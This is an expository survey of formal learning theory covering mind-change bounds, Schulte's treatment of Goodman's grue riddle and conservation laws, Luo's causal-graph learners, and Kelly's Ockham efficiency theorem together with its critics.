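After the string 10, both 1x and x0 fit tightly, and Angluin's learner happens to choose 1x. The string 00 refutes 1x, so the learner switches to x0, and 11 then forces it to switch to x. It has changed its mind twice, although one change was enough after the first string. The change from 1x to x0 was avoidable because the order was still 1. Choosing x0 first would not have helped, since 11 could have come before 00.

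The optimal learner outputs "?" after seeing 10 because 1x and x0 have the same order. When 00 appears and rules out 1x, the learner conjectures x0, and it changes its mind only when 11 appears.

In general, this learner waits for two strings made by replacing the variable in one pattern with two different single symbols. For example, 10 and 00 both come from x0. Angluin had proved that any one-variable pattern that produces two such strings also produces every other string that the first pattern does. The first pattern therefore has the smallest language that fits, and no other remaining language has as high an order.

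The test is fast, because the time it takes grows only in proportion to the amount of data. The learner lines up the shortest strings, keeps each symbol on which they all agree and writes x wherever they differ. It then checks whether the result fits the longer strings. From 10, 11 and 111, for example, it gets 1x, which fits 111 if x stands for 11.

### Speed against stability

The optimal learner sometimes finds the true pattern later than Angluin's learner does. If the pattern is 1x and the data begin with 10 and 11, Angluin's learner may be right from the first string, while the optimal learner has to wait for the second. Luo reports that a learner like Angluin's converges at least as early as an optimal one on every list, and earlier on some.

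Luo proves that if every language has a finite number of ever larger languages above it, one strongly optimal learner is faster than all the others. This learner conjectures the language of highest order when there is only one, and outputs "?" otherwise.

The learner can also give a more informative answer than "?". Luo considers learners who may name several languages at once and who change their minds only when the new set is not contained in the old one. After seeing 10, such a learner can answer "1x or x0", and narrowing this to x0 does not count as a mind change. If the accumulation order is finite, the best mind-change bound is the same as for learners who name one language or none.

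Schulte (2001), in *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, works out how many extra mind changes a method may have to make in order to be fast. He calls a reliable method data-minimal if no other reliable method is sometimes faster and never slower, which is the standard of speed from the raven example. A reliable method is data-minimal exactly when it always has an answer and there is always some possible continuation of the data on which it would keep that answer forever.

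Schulte counts the mind changes that an initial answer H may force as follows:

- H forces one change if H may be false.
- H forces n+1 changes if there is a possible stream on which H is false, and the true answer on that stream still forces n changes however much of the stream has arrived.

Data-minimal methods can also have trouble when evidence refutes H and leaves only answers that each force n changes. A patient method could retreat to "?" and wait for more data, but a data-minimal one has to choose a new answer immediately. Schulte proves that these rules give the exact bound for each kind of method, provided the patient method may also wait before its first answer.

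After the string 10, the bound is one for a patient learner and two for a data-minimal one. The difference can be much larger. Suppose the question is which sequence of heads and tails ten coin tosses will produce. A patient method waits for the last toss and never changes its mind. A data-minimal method always has a guess, and each toss may refute it, so it may need ten changes.

Schulte's theorems give the number of extra changes, but whether they are worth accepting depends on the inquirer. Angluin's learner may be a better choice for someone who can easily correct a mistake than for someone who has to rebuild a laboratory after each change.

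### Goodman's riddle

In Goodman's riddle, the aim of avoiding mind changes determines which generalization an inquirer may adopt. Call an emerald grue(t) if it is green and examined before time t, or blue and not examined before t. A green emerald examined before t is therefore both green and grue(t). Goodman asked why a sample of such emeralds should lead us to conclude that all emeralds are green rather than that all are grue(t).

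Suppose we examine one emerald at each time, and either all emeralds are green or all are grue(t) for some t = 1, 2, 3, …. A method that always predicts that the next emerald will be blue is unreliable, because it never reaches the right answer if all emeralds are green. But a method can still be reliable if it makes this prediction a thousand times before switching to "all green".

The lowest bound on mind changes is one, which the natural method achieves by projecting "all green" until a blue emerald appears at some time t, and then switching to "all grue(t)", which must be true. Suppose another method projects "all grue(3)" after one green emerald. If the emeralds at times 2 and 3 are green, it must give up this answer. If they stay green after that, it must eventually project "all green", and a later blue emerald would force a second change. The same argument works for any grue(t), so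 after a sample of green emeralds, a method with a bound of one may answer only "all green" or "?". Schulte and Kevin Kelly proved that the natural method is the only method with this bound that is also data-minimal.

This result does not depend on the inquirer's vocabulary. Goodman pointed out that we could treat "grue" and "bleen" as the basic words, where "bleen" means blue before t and green from then on. "Green" would then mean "grue before t and bleen from then on", which makes it look like the artificial word. But someone who spoke this way would consider the same streams of observations possible, and the same observations would rule out each one. No finite sample entails that all emeralds are green, whereas a first blue emerald at time t entails that they are all grue(t). The bound depends only on such entailments, which translation does not change.

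The argument does depend on which hypotheses are possible. If the time t of the color change cannot be later than some time m, an inquirer can wait until m and never change her mind. If she wants a data-minimal method instead, she can start with either "all green" or "all grue(m)" and change her mind at most once. The argument favors "all green" alone only if the color change has no last possible date.

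Schulte also considers emeralds that may change color more than once. If up to n changes of color are possible, the bound is n, and a data-minimal method that achieves it still projects "all green" as long as every emerald has been green. In a variant that Kelly named the Hypergrue problem, up to t more changes may follow a first change of color at time t, so no fixed number of mind changes is enough. Schulte gives an ordinal bound of ω·2, but ω suffices, because the counter can fall from ω to t at the first change of color and by one at each later change.

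David Chart replied to Schulte in 2000 with a version of the riddle in which the optimal conjecture after a sample of green emeralds is "all grue". He used "gruegr" predicates, which describe emeralds that are green up to some time, then blue for a while, and then green for good. A small example shows how this can happen. Fix one time t and suppose there are three kinds of possibility:

- All emeralds are green.
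- They are green before t and blue from then on.
- They are green before t, blue from t until some later time s, and green from then on.

If an inquirer starts with "all grue(t)", she needs at most one change, since a green emerald at t or any later time reveals the truth. If she starts with "all green", a blue emerald at t refutes that hypothesis. If blue emeralds keep appearing, she must eventually project "all grue(t)", and a later green one then forces a second change.

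Chart concluded that "means-ends epistemology does not resolve Goodman's problem", since we would first need to know which hypotheses to consider. In *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously*, Schulte accepted the construction and took it as proof that his theory has no bias toward "green". He claimed to have answered only which hypothesis to choose on given evidence, once we have decided which ones to take seriously. He had used the possibilities in his own version because they appear in Goodman's writings.

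This reply defends the theorem, but it means that mind-change bounds don't explain what makes "green" a better candidate than "grue" before inquiry begins. On one reading, that is what Goodman was asking.

### Conservation laws

The set of possibilities is less controversial in particle physics. Luo and Schulte show that only one uniformly optimal method there always has a conjecture consistent with the data. This method adopts the conservation laws that rule out as many unobserved reactions as possible.

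The reason is the same as for the ravens. Suppose the observed reactions leave open whether some further reaction can occur. A physicist who adopts laws that permit it will eventually have to forbid it if she keeps observing neither it nor anything that implies it. If it then occurs, she has to permit it again. A physicist who forbids it from the start changes her mind only if it occurs.

Schulte's *From Learning Theory to Particle Physics* connects this method with Murray Gell-Mann's "totalitarian principle", which states that anything not prohibited is compulsory. If every permitted reaction occurs, then some law must prohibit any reaction that never occurs. The learning problem needs a similar assumption, because the method would be permanently wrong about a reaction that was possible but never observed.

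The method does not single out the physicists' own quantities, such as electric charge and baryon number. Any other set of quantities that permits exactly the same reactions would be an equally good answer.

Schulte later extended the method to posit undetected particles if this helps to rule out more unobserved reactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, with the known particle data, the extended method rediscovers the electron antineutrino. Physicists still want to know whether this particle is distinct from the electron neutrino. If the two are the same, two neutrons should be able to turn into two protons and two electrons without emitting any neutrinos.

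Schulte's program also found a new reaction that conservation laws of this kind would permit if the neutrino and antineutrino were the same particle. An upsilon and a lambda particle turn into a proton, an electron and two muons of opposite charge. But he notes that the reaction violates another constraint, that the number of fermions (the class of particles that includes protons and electrons) can change only by an even number, so not observing it would not show that the neutrino and antineutrino are different.

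### Causal graphs

The data always leave a single best conjecture about conservation laws, but several conjectures about a causal graph can tie, and an optimal learner then has to suspend judgment. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. Luo's learner receives reports that two variables depend on each other, either unconditionally or given the values of other variables. Luo assumes that every report is correct and that every dependence implied by the true graph is eventually reported. Graphs that imply the same dependencies count as one answer, because no such evidence can distinguish them.

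Luo proves that the best bound for v variables is v(v−1)/2, the number of pairs that could have a direct link. The order of a graph is the number of links it lacks. An optimal learner may therefore conjecture a graph only if no other graph explains the reported dependencies with as few links. *Mind change optimal learning of Bayes net structure* (Schulte, Luo and Greiner, 2010) treats data that include independencies as well as dependencies.

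For example, suppose a gardener wants to know how rain, a sprinkler and wet grass are related. With three variables, the bound is three.

| New report | Graphs with the fewest links | Answer | Mind changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No links | No links | 0 |
| Rain and wet grass are dependent | Rain linked to wet grass | Rain linked to wet grass | 1 |
| The sprinkler and wet grass are dependent | Four graphs with two links | ? | 2 |
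| Each pair is dependent given the third variable | Rain and the sprinkler both affect wet grass | Rain and the sprinkler both affect wet grass | 2 |
| Rain and the sprinkler are dependent | All three pairs linked | All three pairs linked | 3 |

In the third row, rain and the sprinkler may both affect the grass, or the three variables may form a chain with any one of them in the middle. For instance, rain might affect only the sprinkler, which wets the grass. Each of the three reports in the fourth row rules out one of the chains. A gardener who always guessed one of the simplest graphs could go through all three chains before reaching the right graph with two links, making six changes in total.

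In practice, the reports would come from statistical tests, which can be wrong. Luo's learner does not treat a failure to find a dependence as evidence that there is none, but his theorem assumes that no test finds a dependence that does not exist.

Under an assumption about randomized computation, Luo shows that the optimal learner's conjectures are also NP-hard to compute, so no known algorithm can compute them quickly in every case. Bouckaert had already proved that finding a graph with the fewest links is NP-hard, even for a learner who does not have to check for ties. Luo therefore designed an approximate method that searches for a graph with a good statistical score, but the graph must also explain the dependencies that the tests have found. In simulations with small samples, two standard algorithms found far fewer links than the true graphs contained. Luo's method missed fewer links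 but added more false ones.

### The limits of computation

Luo and Schulte's theorem guarantees that a uniformly optimal learner exists whenever a question has a mind-change bound, but not that a program can carry out its method. For some yes-or-no questions, no program can. Suppose the first observation is the text of a computer program, and the question is whether that program ever halts. The text settles the answer, so an uncomputable method can give it immediately and never change its mind. If a computable method never changed its mind, its first answer would always be correct, and it would solve Turing's halting problem. A computable method can therefore do no better than Putnam's procedure, which may have to change from "no" to "yes".

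This argument does not carry over directly to languages, because a learner may conjecture a program that lists the right language without having determined what the program will list. Luo and Schulte left open whether some class of languages has a computable learner with a mind-change bound but no uniformly optimal computable learner.

The task is easier for classes in which a program can compute the order of each language. Among patterns of a fixed length n, Luo proves that the order of a pattern's language is n minus the number of different variables in the pattern. A program can therefore list the finitely many patterns that fit the data and conjecture the one with the fewest variables, or output "?" if there is a tie.

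For patterns of any length, the order equals the inclusion depth, which is the length of the longest chain of ever larger languages above the pattern's own. Luo (2005), in *Compute Inclusion Depth of a Pattern*, asked whether a simple formula gives this depth for every pattern p:

depth(p) = 2|p| − var(p) − 1,

where |p| is the length of the pattern and var(p) is the number of different variables in it. For the pattern 0x1, the formula gives 2·3 − 1 − 1 = 4. Luo's chain for this pattern has four steps, and y is a second variable:

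| Pattern | Strings it produces | 2\|p\| − var(p) − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | All nonempty strings | 0 |
| xy | Strings with at least two symbols | 1 |
| x1 | Strings with at least two symbols that end in 1 | 2 |
| xy1 | Strings with at least three symbols that end in 1 | 3 |
| 0x1 | Strings with at least three symbols that start with 0 and end in 1 | 4 |

The depth is at least the formula's value. Starting from x, we can add one new variable at a time until the pattern has length |p|, which takes |p| − 1 steps. We can then replace variables one by one with a fixed symbol or another variable, which takes |p| − var(p) steps. Each step makes the language smaller. The open question is whether some pattern has a longer chain.

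No pattern does if 2|p| − var(p) always increases when we replace a pattern with one whose language is a proper subset of the first pattern's. Luo's program confirmed this for all patterns of up to seven symbols, but checking longer ones would have taken too much computing time. A 2026 version of the note still lists the question as open.

A general proof may be difficult because no program can decide, for every pair of patterns, whether one's language includes the other's. Bremer and Freydenberger, in *Inclusion Problems for Patterns With a Bounded Number of Variables*, show that this remains true when the number of variables is limited, if the limit is fairly large. For smaller limits, they describe an open inclusion problem related to the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add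 1 when it is odd. But Luo points out that computing the depth may not require comparing arbitrary pairs of patterns.

If the formula is correct, a learner who has seen one string of m symbols knows she needs at most 2m − 1 mind changes. She should first conjecture that the language contains only that string, because a pattern with m fixed symbols and no variables has the greatest depth of all the patterns that fit.

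## Kelly's argument that preferring simple theories minimizes retractions

Ockham's razor is the policy of choosing the simplest theory that fits the data. The ornithologist who concludes that all ravens are black follows it, as does the physicist who assumes that no unobserved reaction can occur. In both cases, no reliable method has a lower mind-change bound than theirs. Since 2002, Kevin Kelly has argued that something similar holds for many scientific questions, and that this explains how preferring simple theories can help people find a truth that may be complex. He calls mind changes "retractions".

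### A thermometer with no mercury

Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, compares Ockham's razor to a thermometer with no mercury in it. A working thermometer's reading changes with the temperature, but the razor selects the simplest theory however complex the truth is. Someone who already knows that the truth is simple does not need the razor, and anyone else seems to have no reason to trust it.

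Kelly rejects the usual defenses of preferring simple theories, such as that they explain more or are easier to test. He argues that if the truth is complex, the true theory lacks these advantages, and wanting them does not make a simple theory true.

Bayesians represent beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives. If they start by giving simple theories higher probabilities, they assume what they need to show. A subtler argument starts with a simple theory and a complex one at 50 per cent each. Suppose the complex theory has ten versions, which share its 50 per cent equally, and the data rule out all but one. If the simple theory fits the data as well as the surviving version does, it is now ten times as probable as the complex theory. Kelly objects that it was already ten times as probable as that version before any data arrived, so the preference for simplicity was there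 from the start.

Statisticians have a different reason to prefer simple models. A model with many adjustable parameters tends to fit the random noise in a sample, which makes its predictions worse. But a simplified model may predict better even when the statistician knows that the truth is complex, so this argument does not show that Ockham's razor leads to true theories. The difference between accurate prediction and truth matters to anyone who wants to intervene. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2010) point out in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods* that the number of ashtrays might predict cancer rates accurately but be a poor guide to the effects of banning ashtrays.

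Reaching the truth eventually is also not enough to justify the razor, because people with very different preferences do so too. Salmon made this complaint about Reichenbach's defense of induction.

Kelly's answer is that good directions need not point towards the destination. In *Ockham's Razor and the Highway to the Truth* (2004), he notes that a driver may have to turn away from home to get on the freeway. In a longer version of the story, a driver lost in a small town asks a resident for the way home. She sends every stranger to the same highway ramp, although she does not know where any of them live. A driver who ignores her follows ever narrower roads into the mountains, gives up, drives back past her and takes the highway. Her advice would have saved him that U-turn, although he would still have had to follow the highway's bends.

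### Effects that may appear at any time

Kelly (2007) gives the argument a mathematical form in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*. Suppose a scientist wants to know which powers of x occur in a polynomial law. She can measure the law's values more and more precisely, but never exactly. If her measurements so far fit a constant, they also fit a very slightly tilted line. If the law really is a tilted line, precise enough measurements will eventually rule out a constant. Kelly calls such a discovery an effect. Data that fit the line also fit a very slightly curved parabola, so another effect may follow. Only real effects ever appear, but they may take arbitrarily long to do so.

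In the general model, the set of possible effects may be infinite, but only finitely many will ever appear. At each stage, a laboratory reports all the effects it has detected so far. The question is which effects will ever appear, and a method answers with a finite set of effects or with "?". If infinitely many effects could appear, no method would be reliable.

Kelly states two rules for methods:

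- **Ockham's razor:** answer only with the exact set of effects seen so far, or with "?".
- **Stalwartness:** after answering with the effects seen so far, keep that answer until a new effect appears.

The same model approximately describes the search for conservation laws, where an effect is a reaction that violates a law, and the search for the variables that a quantity depends on.

### The game with zero, one and two particles

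In Kelly's simplest example, the effects are particles. A machine emits them one at a time, at irregular intervals, and a physicist wants to know how many it will emit in total. She knows only that the number is finite.

An Ockham method can always answer with the number of particles so far. A hasty method starts with "one" before any particle has appeared. If none comes for a long time, it switches to "zero", and from then on it answers like the Ockham method. A demon can play against the hasty method as follows:

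1. The demon emits nothing until the method switches from "one" to "zero", as any reliable method eventually must.
2. The demon emits a particle, and the method has to return to "one".
3. The demon emits another particle, and the method has to switch to "two".

The demon can stop after any step, and the hasty method will then have retracted once, twice or three times, depending on the step. The Ockham method starts with "zero", so it does not retract in the first step. The table also includes a method that, after every particle, again guesses one more than has appeared.

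| Particles in total | Ockham method | Hasty method, worst case | Method that jumps ahead every time, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | zero (0 retractions) | one, zero (1) | one, zero (1) |
| 1 | zero, one (1) | one, zero, one (2) | one, zero, two, one (3) |
| 2 | zero, one, two (2) | one, zero, one, two (3) | one, zero, two, one, three, two (5) |

If the machine emits exactly one particle, the hasty method's first answer is true, but the method can still do worse than the Ockham method because it may retract that answer and later have to return to it. Kelly uses this to explain why a complex guess can be a poor way to find a complex truth. In general, a method that guesses n particles before it has seen any can be forced back to zero and then up through every number to n, making n+1 retractions, one more than the Ockham method.

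The game can also start later. Kelly imagines a researcher who has seen two particles and has already retracted two reports in the top journal. To avoid retracting "two" as well, she guesses "three". If no new particle appears for long enough, she has to go back to "two", and a demon can then emit the third particle.

### Comparing methods level by level

These are worst cases. Like the contrary method for ravens, the hasty method does better on some data streams, for instance when exactly one particle appears and it appears early.

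Comparing methods by their worst case over the whole question does not favor the Ockham method either. As with a pump that may fail any finite number of times, no reliable method has a finite limit on its retractions.

Kelly takes his solution from computer science. A program that sorts lists has no maximum running time, because lists can have any length, so computer scientists compare programs on lists of the same length. Kelly compares methods on data streams of the same complexity, which he defines as the number of effects still to come. If S(w) is the set of all effects that appear on the stream w, and S(e) is the set of those in the data e so far, the complexity of w given e is

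c(w, e) = |S(w)| − |S(e)|,

where the bars stand for the number of effects in a set. Level n consists of all the streams that continue e and have complexity n.

Within each level, Kelly looks at three costs in the worst case: the number of retractions, the times at which they occur, and the number of false answers. One method does at least as well as another only if none of the three is worse, so he never has to decide how many false answers are as bad as one retraction. He compares only methods that have given the same answers until now, since nobody can change the past. This leads to two definitions:

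- A reliable method is efficient at e if it does at least as well in every level as every reliable rival with the same past answers.
- A reliable method is strongly beaten at e if some reliable rival with the same past answers does strictly better in every level that contains any streams.

Kelly's efficiency theorem establishes that, for any reliable method for the effects question and any data e, three conditions are equivalent from e onwards: the method follows both Ockham's razor and stalwartness, it is efficient, and it is never strongly beaten. A reliable method that violates Ockham's razor or stalwartness is therefore worse than some rival in every level.

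One half of the proof counts the retractions of a method that follows both rules. After e, the method retracts at most once for each new effect, so at most n times in level n. It may also have to retract at e itself, if e contains an effect that contradicts its last answer, but then its rivals must give up that answer too, at e or later. The other half shows that a demon can force n retractions from any reliable method, as it can with pump failures.

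The other half of the argument uses the game against the demon. If a method names an effect that has not appeared, the demon holds back all further effects until the method retracts and names only those it has seen. The demon then reveals n more effects, forcing a retraction for each, so the method makes n+1 retractions in level n. A method that violates stalwartness drops the simplest answer when no new effect has appeared, and the demon can make it return to that answer before revealing any more effects.

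The timing of retractions matters for someone who has already broken the rules. Suppose the physicist has answered "one" although no particle has appeared. She retracts once if she returns to "zero" now, and a demon can force the same retraction later if she doesn't. She therefore has a reason to return only if an early retraction is better than a late one. Kelly argues that it is, because people may base other conclusions on a false answer in the meantime. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson add that even a true belief is not knowledge if true information could force the believer to give it up. They acknowledge that economists often discount later losses, which would be a reason to delay. Someone who discounts later retractions in this way still has a reason never to abandon the razor, but has no reason to return to it after abandoning it.

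The theorem is weaker when the background assumptions exclude some sets of effects. Suppose the effects will be a alone, b alone, or b and c. Before any effect appears, "a alone" and "b alone" are equally simple, and the razor allows only "?". A method that guesses "b alone" must retract if a appears, while one that waits does not. But if b and then c appear, both methods retract once. The guesser does worse only in level 0, so it is beaten but not strongly beaten.

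Kelly and Mayo-Wilson exclude such cases with a condition on chains of possible sets of effects. Each set in a chain contains the one before it and makes a different theory true. If a chain cannot be lengthened, no other chain may be longer. The example violates this condition because "a alone" forms a chain that cannot be lengthened, but the chain from "b alone" to "b and c" is longer. Polynomial laws and causal graphs meet the condition.

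### Methods that choose at random

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always makes the same move can lose every round, and a player who chooses at random does better in the worst case. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson asked whether random choice could also beat Ockham's razor. They proved that a method that follows both rules without randomness does at least as well at every level as any random method that converges to the truth.

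Suppose a method tosses a coin to decide whether to start with "zero" or "one". Its expected number of retractions in the worst case is 0.5 if there are no particles in total, 1.5 if there is one and 2.5 if there are two, compared with 0, 1 and 2 for the Ockham method. Randomness doesn't help against the demon because, unlike an opponent in rock-paper-scissors, the demon does not have to guess the next move. If no particle appears, the probability that a reliable method answers "zero" must approach 1, so the demon can wait until it is above 99 per cent, or any other level below 100, and then emit a particle.

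It is also a bad idea for a method to toss a coin at every stage to decide between the simplest answer and "?", because at each toss from the second onwards it has a one-in-four chance of withdrawing an answer it has just given.

The theorem covers the number of retractions, their times and the number of false answers, each measured both by its expected value and by what Kelly and Mayo-Wilson call a loss "in chance". If the probability that a method gives a particular answer falls from 0.9 to 0.2, for example, that counts as 0.7 of a retraction in chance. The result holds for any combination of the three that includes the times. If the comparison includes the number of retractions but not their times, the result holds only under further conditions, and only for methods that follow the rules from the start.

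Counting only false answers would not be enough to rank the methods. In every level above 0, a demon can make any reliable method repeat a false answer any number of times, so the worst-case count is infinite for all of them.

In this theorem, the methods are random but the data are not. Kelly expected the same pattern with statistical data, and gives an example that uses the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that rewards a model's fit and penalizes its parameters. The question is which of two averages are zero, when their true values are 0.05 and 0.005. The criterion favors "both are zero" with a sample of about 200, switches to "one is zero" at about 30,000, and switches to "neither is zero" only when the sample is in the millions. The small averages behave like effects that take a long time to appear. *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification* (2012)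 uses retractions in chance to prove lower bounds for questions of this kind.

### Confidence in predictions

Some philosophers object that avoiding retractions is convenient but has nothing to do with knowledge. Kelly responds that scientists disapprove of retracted articles because a retraction is a sign that something went wrong. He agrees that retractions can be a sign of progress, but only when they are necessary.

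Kelly also argues step by step. Philosophers agree that it matters whether a hypothesis is verifiable, and a method for a verifiable hypothesis needs at most one retraction, from "no" to "yes". If it matters to be one retraction from the truth, it should also matter to be one retraction from that position, or two from the truth, and so on for any number. This makes a good case that retractions measure how hard a question is, but it does not show that the current answer deserves belief.

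Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, warns critics not to dismiss Kelly's argument as merely practical, but objects to it on other grounds. People trust their lives to scientific theories, for example when they board a plane that engineers have judged safe. The evidence so far fits the accepted theory of flight, but it also fits a variant on which such planes will start to fall from the sky tomorrow. Kelly holds that we choose between such theories mainly by their simplicity. His justification of simplicity should therefore give passengers some confidence that the plane will stay up. But it concerns only the number of retractions on the way to the truth, and is unrelated to how accurate the theory will be tomorrow. Salmon made the same objection to Popper in 1981.

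Fitzpatrick considers two replies on Kelly's behalf. One is that nobody has solved the problem of induction, so we should be content with efficiency. Fitzpatrick answers that prediction is too central to science for efficiency alone to justify its methods. He compares such a justification to a solution to skepticism about the external world that gives people no grounds for believing they have hands.

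Kelly could also let scientists assign probabilities to theories in whatever way leads efficiently to the truth, and base predictions on those probabilities. Fitzpatrick replies that scientists would then have chosen the probabilities for their long-run effects, and would have no reason to expect accurate predictions in the short run.

This objection stands, because in the particle game the razor allows the same answers whether or not another particle is likely within the hour. Kelly himself says that the razor does not indicate the truth, since any number of retractions may still lie ahead. The theorem can therefore justify a policy for changing theories, but not confidence in the theory that the policy currently selects. Fitzpatrick suggests that a general justification may be less necessary than Kelly thinks if, as Elliott Sober has argued, much of the support that scientists credit to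 simplicity comes from local background knowledge.

Fitzpatrick also doubts that scientists can often guarantee convergence to the truth. No method can guarantee this if two theories agree on every possible observation. Kelly accepts this and says that in such cases the razor leads only to a theory that fits all the observations.

### Hostile data and unequal costs

*Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the particle game to general readers. One commenter complained that the game treats nature as maximally adversarial and that its rules seem designed to favor Ockham's razor. The post's author replied that Kelly's argument need not assume that simple theories are more probable. Kelly makes the same point when he says that a worst-case argument treats every possible world equally.

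Kelly also works out what happens if we use probabilities instead. Suppose the question is only whether any effect will appear. An Ockham method answers "no" until one does. A rival answers "yes", switches to "no" if nothing has appeared by some deadline, and switches back if an effect appears later. Let a be the probability that no effect ever appears, b the probability that one appears by the deadline, and c the probability that the first appears after it. The expected numbers of retractions are

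- b + c for the Ockham method;
- a + 2c for the rival.

The Ockham method does better only if b is less than one half. If a is 0.2, b is 0.7 and c is 0.1, its expected number of retractions is 0.8 and the rival's is only 0.4. Setting the rival's deadline late enough makes c arbitrarily small. The Ockham method is therefore sure to do at least as well as every such rival only if the probability that no effect appears is at least one half.

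Kelly concludes that Bayesians must either assume that simple theories are probable or reject the razor. But the calculation also partly supports the critics, because a physicist with good evidence that the first particle usually comes early can expect fewer retractions if she starts with "at least one". The theorem gives her a reason to follow the razor only if she cares more about the worst case than about the average.

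The theorem also counts every retraction equally, although some theories may be much harder to abandon than others. Kelly has a partial answer, because a demon can force any reliable rival to adopt all the theories that the Ockham method adopts, in the same order. If the difficulty of a retraction depends only on which theory the physicist gives up, the demon can force a hasty rival to make retractions just as hard as the Ockham method's, plus an extra one.

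This does not help if some false answers are worse than others. An engineer may think that a false "no more failures" is far worse than an extra retraction, and prefer to predict a failure that never comes. In Kelly's comparison, the number of false answers makes no difference above level 0, because in the worst case it is infinite for every reliable method. The count of retractions also treats giving up a true answer the same as giving up a false one. Konstantin Genin and Kelly made the difference between the two central to a later version of the argument.

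### The choice of question

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a friend of Kelly's, likes the idea of the razor as a guide to inquiry. But in *Occam's Razor* (2016), he finds some features of the definitions of "complexity" and "faster" not fully convincing. He expects these problems can be solved.

Complexity is a problem because it depends on the question. Another comment on the LessWrong post describes a machine that has emitted a particle every ten seconds for a million seconds. If the physicist assumes that the total is finite and asks what it is, the razor allows only "100,000" and "?". Neither answer predicts another particle in ten seconds. The post's author replied that the result changes if the physicist instead asks whether the machine will always emit a particle every ten seconds, because "always" is then the simplest answer until a particle fails to appear. But the author also called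 the result for the original question a regrettable flaw.

Kelly can answer part of this objection. His general definition of complexity starts from the sequences of answers that a demon can force from every reliable method, rather than from a list of effects. It ranks possibilities by how long a chain of such sequences leads up to them. Like Schulte's solution to Goodman's riddle, it does not depend on the inquirer's vocabulary. The link with forced retractions also makes this an account of simplicity and not just any order of preference. Lu notes, for example, that the order used to guarantee finitely many wrong predictions does not define simplicity.

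The order of simplicity can change with the question. If a scientist asks whether a law is "linear or cubic" or "quadratic", the first answer is simpler as long as the data look linear, even though it includes cubic laws. Kelly considers this dependence an advantage, because efficiency always means efficiency at some task. He thinks it also explains why statisticians who test a precise law treat it as the default hypothesis. When the only question is whether that law is true, it is the simplest answer until the data refute it.

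This answers the charge that simplicity depends on vocabulary, but not the charge that it depends on which question is asked and what is assumed in the background, so two physicists with the same record of particles can still get different advice about what to believe. Chart's version of Goodman's riddle raised the same problem. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson acknowledge a related limit, which is that their definition cannot use knowledge about the order or timing of effects. They say that if one effect always follows immediately after another, the two should count as one.

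### Finding the truth soon

Another commenter on LessWrong argued that someone who wants to find the truth quickly, and not just eventually, should measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. Kelly had already objected that this length depends on the programming language, and that a suitable choice of language can reverse any ranking of theories. The post illustrates how such measures can favor larger numbers. In arithmetic expressions that use only ones, addition and multiplication, 12 is simpler than 11 because it takes seven ones and 11 takes eight. A physicist who had seen 11 particles might then guess that there are 12 only because of her notation.

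These are good reasons to doubt that program length leads to the truth quickly, but they do not show that Kelly's razor does. His measure of efficiency includes when retractions happen but not how long a method takes to reach the truth. A method that outputs "?" for the first million stages and then follows both rules is still efficient in his sense. Schulte's standard of speed excludes this method by requiring an answer at every stage, but it does not favor simple answers. If exactly one particle comes early and no others follow, the hasty method is right from the beginning, and any method that starts with "zero" reaches the truth later. A physicist who cares only about speed can therefore start with either answer.

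## Losing a truth already held, with certain and with random evidence

A count of mind changes gives every withdrawn answer the same weight, although it seems worse to withdraw a true answer than a false one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore distinguishes three cases:

- In a progressive mind change, a method gives up a false answer for a true one.
- In a regressive mind change, it gives up a true answer for a false one.
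- It may also give up one false answer for another.

Suppose the first 200 ravens are black and the next is white. The contrary method starts with "not all ravens are black", which is true. After 100 black ravens it switches to "all ravens are black", which is a regressive change, and it switches back at the white raven. The bold method starts with "all ravens are black", and its only change is progressive.

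The encyclopedia credits the distinction to Genin and Kelly's *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness* (short version 2015, long version 2019). They count only regressive changes as failures. One reason comes from defeasibility theories of knowledge, which hold that a true belief is knowledge only if no further truth would make the believer give it up. If a method makes no regressive changes, its true answers meet this requirement with respect to the inquirer's own observations.

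This standard rules out fewer methods than a count of all mind changes does. In Goodman's riddle, a method could predict a thousand times in a row that the next emerald will be blue before projecting "all emeralds are green". Each wrong prediction forces a mind change, but the method drops a grue hypothesis only when a green emerald has refuted it, so it never loses a true answer. Anyone who cares only about regressive changes therefore has no reason to prefer green to grue. According to the encyclopedia, the remaining restrictions carry more force, because losing the truth is a worse failure than changing one's mind.

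### When one hypothesis is simpler than another

Genin and Kelly call a hypothesis A simpler than a hypothesis B if A entails that B is false but will never be refuted. For example, "all ravens are black" is simpler than "some raven is not black", because if all ravens are black, the second hypothesis is false, but no number of black ravens would refute it. Similarly, a linear law is simpler than a quadratic one.

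The definition adapts Popper's idea that A is at least as simple as B if any evidence that refutes B also refutes A. On his version, adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis can never make it less simple. His version also makes suspended judgment, which no evidence refutes, as complex as an answer can be, so someone who prefers simpler answers could not suspend judgment even before the first observation. Genin (2018) explains in *The Topology of Statistical Inquiry* that he and Kelly avoid both results by comparing only hypotheses that contradict each other.

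This order is related to the ranks from repeatedly removing the hypotheses that finite evidence can single out. If A is simpler than B, evidence can't single out A while B remains, because any evidence consistent with A is also consistent with B. B must therefore be removed first, so A has the higher rank. The encyclopedia states the opposite, that the simpler hypothesis has the lower rank. This must be a mistake, since its raven example gives "all ravens are black" rank 1 and "some raven is not black" rank 0.

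Ranks make any two hypotheses comparable, but the new order leaves some pairs unranked. An example from Kelly's theory shows what difference this makes. Suppose the effects that will appear are a alone, b alone, or b and c. Before any effect has appeared, three standards permit different answers:

| Standard | Permitted answers |
|---|---|
| Uniform mind-change optimality | "b alone" or "?" |
| Kelly's comparison level by level | "?" |
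| No regressive changes | "a alone", "b alone" or "?" |

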